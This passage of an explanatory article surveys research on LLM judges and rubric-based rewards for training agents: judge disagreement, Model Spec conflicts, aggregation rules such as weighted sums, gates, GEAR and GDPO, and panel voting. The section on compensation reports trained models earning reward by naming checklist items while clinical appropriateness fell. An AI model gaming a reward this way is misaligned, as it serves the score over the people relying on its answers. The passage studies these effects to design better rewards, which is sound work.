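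Much of the disagreement about advice came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of these answers unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all. Most of the other judges assessed the content of the advice. A single dissenter can push alpha below zero. If five judges passed every answer and the sixth failed 79% of them, pairs of verdicts would match about 74% of the time, but alpha would be about −0.15. The actual alpha was closer to zero, presumably because other judges failed some answers too.

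A vote would have hidden this dispute, because five judges would have outvoted Haiku on most answers. The question "Is the answer safe?" did not specify whether an agent should give regulated advice at all.

The researchers also tested whether each judge was consistent when an answer's wording changed but its meaning supposedly did not. They translated every answer into five languages with Google Translate, and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each advice answer in ten ways. These are the results for the safety question.

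| Judge | Advice, across languages | Advice, across rewrites | Obvious harm, across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87.3%) | 0.34 (77.9%) | 0.80 (94.7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | undefined (100%) | 0.13 (98.9%) | 0.50 (84.6%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80.0%) | 0.65 (84.8%) | 0.76 (93.8%) |
| Command-A | 0.09 (98.7%) | 0.08 (98.4%) | 0.37 (94.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98.1%) | 0.49 (97.5%) | 0.79 (97.4%) |
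| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (98.8%) | 0.63 (98.2%) | 0.75 (95.5%) |

Haiku was the steadiest judge on advice by alpha, though one of the least consistent by percentage. It used both verdicts often. GPT-4o-mini had a perfect percentage score, but this means little because it gave the same safety verdict on every advice answer in every language. It was also grading its own answers.

Some of the changed verdicts may have been correct. The ten rewrites included one that was more cautious and one with a stronger endorsement, and a judge could reasonably decide that only the cautious version gave enough warnings. The translations are a fairer test, though machine translation can also alter meaning.

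The judges' explanations revealed clearer faults. Gemini rated the Hindi version of one answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe even though it lacked them too. A single judge can also interpret the same criterion in different ways, just as two judges can. Gemini sometimes took "culturally sensitive" to mean that an answer mentioned the user's culture, and sometimes that it avoided stereotypes.

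Judges may also notice the same fault but disagree about how much it matters. The human examiners in the Thai bar exam study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues disagreed about answers that left out the decisive section of the law. On one such essay, the LLM judges named the missing section in their explanations. The three that the researchers studied most closely still considered the reasoning acceptable, while the strictest human examiner gave the essay 1 out of 10.

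### Repeats, prompts and the choice of judge

Even with the same information and criterion, a verdict can depend on how the developer runs the judge. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of responses repeatedly, and separates four layers of uncertainty: chance, bias, the evaluation procedure and the choice of judge.

Chance accounts for the 13.6% of runs that went against a judge's most common verdict, but few questions were close to this average. The rate averaged 2.9% on 14 questions, mostly factual ones, and 23.6% on the other 15, which were mostly coding, writing and reasoning. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict, a tie, came up in only 44% of runs. The rate can exceed 50% because the judge could choose either response or a tie.

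The judges often had little basis for choosing between the two responses. When they scored the responses separately on a 10-point scale, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, both smaller than a single score's margin of error of about 1.2 points. The comparison prompt allowed a tie, but the judges usually picked a winner.

Developers can reduce random variation by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. In Yagubyan's test, this cut the reversal rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation probably came from how the provider's servers process requests.

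The second cause is bias. GPT-4o-mini favoured the response labelled A on 21 of the 29 questions (72%), which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for whichever response comes first. But the paper also uses "Response A" for the answers that GPT-4o-mini had written, so it may have been favouring its own answers. GPT-4.1-mini favoured A on 17 questions (59%), which could easily be chance.

Larger studies confirm that the order in which responses are presented affects verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that judges that gave consistent verdicts when a comparison was repeated often had a severe position bias. Repeating a comparison in the same order would only reproduce that bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the two responses reversed 32.0% of verdicts from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 11.7 to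 14.7% of verdicts from the stronger MiniMax models.

The third layer is the evaluation procedure, which includes the temperature setting and the wording of the judge's prompt. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt that was meant to be equivalent to the first and tried it on 10 questions with two judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 comparisons (25%). This figure probably overstates the effect of wording, because the second prompt also told the judge to think step by step. Each majority also came from only 20 runs, so the verdict on a close question could have changed by chance.

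The last layer is the choice of judge. The two models had the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 questions (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. Yagubyan concludes that about one result in four depends on which judge a developer selects. The results for individual questions suggest that the layers overlap. On six of the seven questions where the judges differed, at least one had gone against its own majority verdict in more than a quarter of its runs. On the seventh, the judges consistently preferred opposite responses.

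The four layers are not independent, so it would be a mistake to add them up. A pair of nearly equal responses can produce reversals between runs, prompts and judges at once. In Im's study, by contrast, the judge hardly ever changed its verdict but was still wrong about two-fifths of the time. Judge error can also depend on the agent under test. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines how it changes between versions of an agent.

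### When the rules contradict each other

Sometimes the judges disagree because the document they apply supports more than one verdict. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long set of rules for how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests on which these rules conflict.

Researchers started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had language models write requests that put two of these values in conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. The researchers measured how much the answers to each request differed, then had three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) check the answers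 of five OpenAI models against the whole Model Spec.

Claude, o3 and Gemini judged 5,000 answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers, depending on the pair. Claude objected to 48.1% of the answers, o3 to 35.5% and Gemini to 36.5%.

Claude was stricter overall, but that explains only part of the disagreement. The published rates imply that Claude alone objected to about 22.5% of the answers and o3 alone to about 10%. If Claude had applied a stricter version of the same standard, o3 would rarely have objected to an answer that Claude accepted. Zhang and colleagues checked the cases and attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the rules and few to oversight.

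In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the agent supplied it. o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained no false statements. Claude judged it non-compliant because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The rule on factual accuracy does not specify whether an omission can violate it. In another case, Claude accepted an agent's explanation of how banks assess loans as educational, but o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

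A clearer definition could settle both of those cases, but not one in which two rules conflict. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions, and it also restricts dangerous information. If a researcher asks for information that could be misused, answering may break the safety rule and refusing may break the rule about good intentions, so a judge can find fault with either response.

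To find such conflicts, Zhang and colleagues looked for requests on which all five OpenAI models failed the check. They reasoned that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. By the judges' majority vote, all five models failed on 0.7% of the requests where their answers were similar and on 9.7% of those where their answers diverged most.

That pattern supports their reasoning but does not prove that each request exposes a contradiction, since five models from one company may share a weakness. The count also depends heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' verdicts. When one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, all five models failed on 49.4% of the most divergent requests. The apparent number of faults in the Model Spec therefore depends partly on the disagreement the researchers were trying to explain.

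Verdicts may also change when a judge applies a long document of rules all at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that judges tend to be more lenient about a rule when it appears among many others than when it appears alone.

Two judges can reach opposite verdicts from the same document. In one of the disputed answers, an agent declined a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini rated the refusal compliant because the Model Spec lets a model politely push back against a request that runs counter to the user's interests. Claude rated it non-compliant because the Model Spec lets users have their own material transformed even when it is sensitive. The Model Spec contains both provisions, so OpenAI would have to state which takes priority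 to settle the case.

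## How are verdicts on several criteria turned into one reward?

A training algorithm needs one number for each response. If evaluators give separate verdicts on safety, accuracy and brevity, the developer needs an aggregation rule, a formula or procedure that combines them. When an agent can't satisfy every criterion at once, this rule determines which failures reduce its reward least.

### Adding up the criteria, or asking for one score

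Gunjal and colleagues compared two rules in their experiments with medical and science questions. In explicit aggregation, an LLM judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = total weight of the criteria the response meets / total weight of all criteria

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however many criteria the rubric has. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about common errors had a weight of 0.9 and were worded positively, so a response earned the points by avoiding the error.

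In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric, including the importance labels, decides how much each missed criterion matters, and gives the response one score from 1 to 10. This method produced the best results overall, including the 35.9% on HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret. A developer using a weighted sum can see which criteria lowered a response's score. Implicit aggregation requires the developer to trust the judge's trade-offs, and Pan and colleagues found that judges often make these without stating them.

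### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

Suppose a rubric for the paracetamol question has five criteria. A warning against other medicines that contain paracetamol has a weight of 5. Four easier criteria have a weight of 2 each: stating the dose, explaining how the drug lowers a fever, suggesting fluids, and keeping a friendly tone. The weights add up to 13.

An answer that omits the warning but meets the other four criteria scores 8/13, or 0.62. An answer that gives only the warning and the dose scores 7/13, or 0.54. Training will favour the first answer, an effect called compensation, even though the warning has two and a half times the weight of any other criterion.

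A weight above 6 for the warning would reverse the order of these two answers, and a weight above 8 would let it outscore the other four criteria together. But each criterion the developer adds to the rubric raises the weight the warning needs. Four optional criteria (1.2 in total) outweigh an essential one under the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used.

Weights also don't reflect how hard each criterion is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that, under a weighted sum, the expected reward is the sum of each criterion's share of the total weight times the probability that the agent meets it. If two criteria have equal weights, the same increase in that probability therefore adds the same reward for either one. If one requires a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care and the other a reminder to drink water, the agent can earn the second reward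 with far less skill. This argument is about what the reward encourages and doesn't prove what an agent will learn, so the researchers tested it.

### The same criteria under different rules

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on RubricHub's medical prompts, with the same training algorithm throughout. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that clinicians wrote and the researchers did not use in training. One of these criteria is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text.

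| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case. Training made its answers four times as long on average. Length was not the main problem, though, since answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate.

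The grouped version and the overall score are the cleanest test of aggregation, because they left every criterion unchanged. In the grouped version, a response earned a group's combined weight only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the overall score recovered nearly two-fifths. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also uses groups, but it rewrites each one as a single description and adds a condition that voids it, such as a delay in urgent care. In medicine, ProRubric did no better than the overall score.

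Grouping doesn't automatically favour the critical criterion. If the paracetamol rubric puts the warning and the dose in one group and the other three criteria in another, the answer with the warning and the dose scores 7/13 and the answer without the warning scores 6/13. But if the answer with the warning had suggested fluids instead of stating the dose, it would have completed neither group and scored 0.

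The researchers found the faulty incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra checklist item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping the criteria removed the benefit of naming an item. However, deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points with grouping and 2.2 with ProRubric, perhaps because many of the untrained model's answers were already failing the relevant group.

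More than 60% of the loss in appropriateness remained under every rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this remaining loss to ProRubric still adding up its groups. But a version with a single group, which had nothing to add up, reached only 36.9. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because that version had a weak training signal: in about two-thirds of its sets of sampled responses, every response received the same reward. The criteria may also be partly responsible. All the rubrics in the study rewarded correct material that no criterion required, and these additions made answers more redundant.

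A simpler method, training the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, higher than any reward in the experiment did. Coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. However, imitation lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

Compensation also did less damage outside medicine. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, which the researchers cannot yet explain. LLM judges, not clinicians, scored all of these answers. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained medical model, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

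### Gates on essential criteria

A developer can prevent high scores on other criteria from making up for failure on a critical one by withholding the whole reward when a response fails it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a rule of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics mark each criterion as essential or additional, and evaluators score it from 0 to 1. The reward is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is the weighted sum. A response that repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages also gets 0. In the paracetamol example, if the warning is essential, the answer without it scores 0 and the answer with the warning and the dose keeps its 7/13.

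Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues stretch the scores on each criterion across the responses to the same prompt, because some scores bunch together. A text with one mistake and a text with ten may both score above 0.9. If every response is above a pass threshold, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. Under the published formulas, this can make the gate too strict. If a response passes two essential criteria but is only second best on each, its scores count as two partial passes and it earns nothing.

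Across 15 benchmarks, the method scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training that checked only the final answer, depending on the training data. The best average was 78.2, compared with 73.5 before training. Besides the gate, the two methods differed in their criteria and in how they checked them, so the comparison does not show how much the gate contributed.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a gate more directly. They trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Staying within the limit is easier, and in one run the model earned the full length reward within about 100 training steps while its correctness fell. Halving the length reward's weight hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit.

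They then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. On AIME, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under the usual training method and from 53.1% to 57.7% under their own. But the share of responses that exceeded the length limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% under the usual method and from 0.2% to 12.3% under theirs. A gate like this puts one aim ahead of another, and results on the less important aim can get worse.

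Gates also make a judge's mistakes more serious. Under a weighted sum, a response wrongly failed on one criterion loses only that criterion's weight, but under a gate it can lose the whole reward. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained for their method was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses.

### Criteria that depend on one another

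Some criteria only make sense if a response meets another one first. A clear explanation of a daily limit deserves little credit if the limit is wrong, and a missing medical disclaimer matters only if the answer gives medical advice. A weighted sum counts these verdicts whether or not the other criterion is met. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GEAR that accounts for these dependencies.

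Before training, GEAR builds a graph for each rubric that links each criterion to the criteria it depends on. During training, it reduces the judge's score for a dependent criterion when the condition is unlikely to hold:

adjusted score = judge's score × [q + (1 − q) × r]

Here q is the estimated probability that the response meets the condition, and r is the share of credit it keeps if it doesn't. GEAR sets r to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the dependent criterion applies only if its condition is met. If a criterion has several conditions, GEAR multiplies its score by one such factor for each. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

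Suppose a judge scores an answer 0.9 for explaining the daily limit, but assigns only a 0.2 probability that the limit is correct. With a strong prerequisite, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.32. A hard gate would reduce the score to 0, and a plain weighted sum would leave it at 0.9.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

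| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gates on every dependency | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gates did worse than the weighted sum. Lv and colleagues think the gates discarded valid credit whenever the judge was wrong about a condition. HealthBench rubrics had about 11 dependencies each, so the judge had many chances to make such a mistake. Yu and colleagues applied their gate only to essential criteria, and most of the criteria in their data had answers that a program could check.

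GEAR also discards valid credit, though less than hard gates do. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept 65% of the credit for criteria whose conditions the responses had met, while hard gates kept 23%. It matters which criteria are linked, because a graph with randomly rearranged links did slightly worse on HealthBench than no graph.

A simpler change achieved more than half of GEAR's improvement. When the researchers wrote each condition into the dependent criterion and kept the weighted sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A developer could try this first, since it needs no new formula.

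All three benchmarks grade by rubric, so better coverage could hide a loss of appropriateness, as in the experiment with Qwen3-4B. Excluding ties, people preferred GEAR's answers in 72.9% of comparisons, but these comparisons were with the model trained on a weighted sum, not with the untrained model.

### From rewards to a training signal

The reward is not yet what changes the agent. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which turns rewards into advantages, numbers that tell the algorithm how strongly to reinforce or discourage each response. It works as follows:

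1. The agent's responses to one prompt form a group, and the aggregation rule gives each of them one reward.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
3. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. This gives the response's advantage.
4. It adjusts the agent's parameters to make the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely, and those of responses with negative advantages less likely. The algorithm limits how much any one update can change the agent.

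As a formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every response gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that prompt. If one judge scores every response one point lower than another judge, both produce the same advantages, because the subtraction removes constant differences in severity.

With only two responses, the advantages are always about +0.71 and −0.71 unless the rewards tie, because the division removes the size of the gap. Suppose two evaluators disagree about a pair of responses:

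| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Score from evaluator A | 6 | 4 |
| Score from evaluator B | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 5 |
| Advantage from the sum | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Advantage from A's scores alone | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Advantage from B's scores alone | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| Total of the separate advantages | 0 | 0 |

If the developer adds the scores before calculating the advantage, the first response gets the full advantage, exactly as if B had not objected. If the developer calculates an advantage for each evaluator and then adds the advantages, they cancel and the agent learns nothing from the pair.

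A third method, dividing each score by its maximum, favours the second response. If A scores out of 10 and B out of 1, the totals are 0.6 and 1.4. The developer cannot tell from the scores alone which result is right. That depends on how many of A's points B's objection is worth, which the developer has to decide and which each of these methods sets implicitly.

### Normalising each evaluator separately

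Liu and colleagues argue for separate advantages. Their method, GDPO, applies the subtraction and division to each evaluator's scores:

total advantage = sum over evaluators of weight × (score − that evaluator's group average) / that evaluator's group standard deviation

It then rescales the totals across the whole training batch, so that adding more evaluators doesn't make the updates larger.

The main argument for GDPO is that GRPO loses information by merging rewards before computing advantages. For example, with two pass/fail criteria and two responses, one of which fails both, GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it meets one criterion or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for meeting one and 1.41 for meeting both, so the agent gets a stronger signal when both evaluators prefer the same response.

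GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction. Liu and colleagues also give the example of three responses that each meet exactly one of two criteria, and expect GDPO to produce non-zero advantages where GRPO produces none. Each evaluator's advantages are non-zero, but with equal weights they add up to zero for every response, so the conflict disappears from the training signal, as it did for evaluators A and B.

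GDPO did better than GRPO in the experiments, mostly by small margins. On a test of tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its output had the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3%. Part of this improvement may come from giving the two rewards more equal influence. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness had much more influence on a plain sum. GDPO reduced this difference by normalising each reward separately.

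On AIME, with the ordinary length reward, GDPO beat GRPO by 2.3 to 6.3 points for three models. All three still scored lower than before training, because both methods had also taught them to keep their answers short. For the two stronger models, the methods differed by less than a point on the other four maths benchmarks, and neither was consistently ahead. In a separate comparison, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit from GDPO on science questions for only one of three models. For another, GDPO scored slightly lower than GRPO, at 68.0 compared with 68.7.

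Dividing by each evaluator's own spread has another drawback. If an evaluator gives nearly identical scores, the standard deviation is tiny, and the division enlarges whatever differences remain. Suppose a program checks four responses, and an LLM judge gives all of them almost the same score from 0 to 1:

| Response | Program check | LLM judge | Advantage, scores added first | Advantage, normalised separately |
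|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | +0.86 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.86 | +0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.87 | +0.87 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

With separate normalisation, a difference of just 0.02 between the judge's scores would cause training to discourage response 1, which passed the program check, and encourage response 2, which failed it. Given the margin of error that Yagubyan found in single scores, a gap this small could easily be random. Separate normalisation therefore suits evaluators whose small score differences reflect real differences between the responses. Pass/fail checks by a program are safer in this respect than finely graded scores from a noisy judge.

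### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

A related problem is that criteria with equal weights can affect the reward unequally in a weighted sum without normalisation. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give continuous scores, and defines a criterion's reward gain as the difference between its average score when responses meet it and when they do not. Suppose a judge's scores for the paracetamol warning average 0.9 when the warning is present and 0.1 when it is missing, a gain of 0.8. For a friendly tone, which is harder to judge, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, a gain of 0.2. With equal weights, the warning affects the reward four times as much as the tone.

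In this case the imbalance favours the more important criterion, but it could just as easily favour a trivial one that is easy for the judge to recognise. A criterion's influence on the reward is its weight multiplied by its gain, so a developer who sets only the weights doesn't fully control that influence.

Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, the obvious correction, lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons when Fan and colleagues tested it with Mistral-7B as the judge. They calculated the gains using correct labels and compared results across two datasets and three ways of expressing the scores. Accuracy was how often the judge put every response in a group in the right order. For example, it fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on the other.

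The correction partly failed because it also enlarges errors. Dividing by a gain of 0.2 turns an error of 0.1 in the tone score into an error of 0.5. GDPO has the same weakness, although it divides by a different quantity.

The imbalance still causes mistakes. Mistral-7B ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, but only 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues propose limiting extreme scores instead of equalising the gains. Their method estimates a typical low score and a typical high score from the current group and cuts off anything beyond them. They report that it ranked responses better than the other methods they compared.

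This test ranks responses by how many criteria they meet, so a response that meets four easy criteria ranks above one that meets only the critical criterion. A method can therefore do well on the test even if it lets easy criteria compensate for failing a critical one.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues object to every method that merges the evaluators' signals before updating the agent, including GDPO. They argue that if safety and helpfulness conflict, a single update produces a compromise that serves neither well. Their alternative, PRISM, trains a separate policy (an agent's way of choosing what to write next) for each reward, as well as a negative policy trained to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards.

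PRISM combines the policies as the agent writes. At each step, every policy scores each possible next token. PRISM adds the scores from the separate policies, each multiplied by a weight, and subtracts the weighted score from the negative policy. The subtraction works somewhat like a soft gate, because it makes responses less likely if they fail badly on even one reward. A developer can change the weights without retraining the agent.

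On science questions, PRISM had the best overall score for all three models that Liang and colleagues tested. They report leads of 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points over the next best method, but the 8.0 appears to be wrong. The paper prints an average of 58.5 for that model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but the published results average 47.6, which would reduce the lead to about 2.6 points. Much of the 17.8-point lead came from format. On GPQA, the model with that lead used the right format in 81% of responses with PRISM and 26% with GDPO, while its accuracy was 33.0% with PRISM and 28.3% with GDPO.

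PRISM doesn't separate the rewards completely either. To save memory, all the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. Each reward's policy updates the shared parameters, so conflicting rewards can still interfere with one another. Computation also grows with every reward, because the model has to run once for each policy at every token. The developer still has to choose the weights, but can now delay choosing them until the agent is in use.

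## How can a panel of judges reach one verdict when its members disagree?

A weighted sum combines verdicts on different criteria, but judges on a panel may disagree about the same criterion or rank the same answers differently. The developer then needs a voting rule, and that rule determines which mistakes get through.

### What each voting rule lets through

Suppose three safety judges score an answer 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, and the pass mark is 7. The answer passes if the developer uses the mean, which is exactly 7, or a majority vote, which it wins two to one. It also passes under a unanimity rule that rejects an answer only when every judge fails it. It fails if the developer uses the lowest score.

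Averaging reduces random errors, because a score that is too high tends to cancel one that is too low. It can't remove a bias that all the judges share, and one extreme score can change the result. If the third judge had given a 2, the answer would have failed. A majority vote stops one erratic judge from deciding the verdict, but it also overrules the only judge to notice a danger. Using the lowest score as the verdict lets that judge reject the answer, but it lets a mistaken judge reject it too. Requiring all the judges to agree before an answer is rejected removes most mistaken objections, but also any correct objection that only some of them raise.

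The table shows these effects for three judges whose errors are independent. The accurate judges correctly judge 80% of good answers and 80% of bad ones. The lenient judges catch 25% of bad answers and wrongly fail 4% of good ones.

| The panel rejects an answer if | Accurate judges: bad answers caught | Accurate judges: good answers rejected | Lenient judges: bad answers caught | Lenient judges: good answers rejected |
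|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge fails it (lowest score) | 99.2% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 11.5% |
| Most judges fail it (majority) | 89.6% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 0.5% |
| Every judge fails it (unanimity) | 51.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, like each judge alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives a formula for the cases in between. The result is 82.5% when the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.4, which is close to the average that Kohli (2026) measured among nine LLM judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

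Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, states that if judges err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows. If each is more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes less accurate. This explains why a majority vote of three lenient judges catches fewer bad answers than one lenient judge would, since each is usually wrong about bad answers.

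Voting also reduces the effect of differences in judges' strictness. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges passed 63.5%, 53.6% and 41.7% of the items they checked, and a majority vote limited the influence of the strictest. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) finds that groups of three different models had 37.0% less bias than the average single judge on sentiment and 34.6% less on toxicity. Because the comparison is with the average judge, a developer who already knows which judge is best might gain less.

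### When a minority should be able to reject an answer

Real panels can resemble the lenient one in the table. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs check LLM-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

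Jain and colleagues then let any four of the 14 judges veto a piece of feedback. This rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and kept 95.5% of the valid feedback. But only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so these rates imply that nearly two-thirds of the vetoed feedback was valid.

The veto worked better for estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid, because wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted items partly cancelled out. Its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. When 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, while the veto's hardly changed. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose the threshold of four, so a developer with a different task would need them too.

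Giving every judge a veto makes most sense when a single flaw is enough to make an answer wrong, as in a mathematical proof. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if any of several checks by a language model finds an error. Their method improved steadily with more checks, while majority voting barely helped. If each check has a 30% chance of finding a subtle flaw, a majority vote will usually miss it, but at least one of seven independent checks will find it about 92% of the time. False alarms also accumulate. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs, a panel of seven independent checks will reject about 30% of them.

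In one study, the best method checked the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stopped as soon as it found an error. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini caught 81.6% of the flawed proofs this way. The published scores imply about 66% for a single check. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%. Some of the improvement probably comes from reading smaller parts more closely rather than from the voting rule.

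Some of the apparent false alarms were justified. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 supposedly correct proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected and found that it had identified critical errors in 10. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 such rejections were baseless. The lowest-score rule therefore needs judges that rarely report errors that don't exist. It can also work outside mathematics. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, found that the lowest score from several judges was better than any single judge's score.

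### When the majority goes round in a circle

If judges rank several answers instead of grading each one, a majority vote may not produce a ranking at all. Suppose three judges rank answers A, B and C:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

From best to worst, judge 1 ranks the options A, B, C; judge 2 ranks them B, C, A; and judge 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

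A developer who runs a knockout would choose the winner by choosing the order of the comparisons. If A and B come first, A advances and loses to C. If B and C come first, B advances and loses to A. Rewarding each answer for the comparisons it wins removes the effect of the order, but here every answer wins one, so all three would earn the same reward and the agent would learn nothing from them. Of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, 12 produce a cycle, so judges who ranked the three answers at random would produce one 5.6% of the time.

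In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. It concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If every judge prefers A to B, the panel does too.
- The panel's order of A and B depends only on how the judges order those two, not on where they place C.
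- No single judge always determines the result.

Arrow's theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible set of rankings, so a panel may still avoid cycles. If judges differ only in how long they want an answer to be, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, a majority vote of an odd number of judges never produces a cycle. With only two options, a majority vote meets all of Arrow's conditions, so the theorem doesn't rule out a pass/fail vote on a single answer.

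It also doesn't apply when judges are calibrated so that a score means the same thing from each of them. Averaging their scores always produces a ranking, and adding answer C can't change the order of A and B. If the developer instead normalises each judge's scores separately, as GDPO does, adding C can reverse their order.

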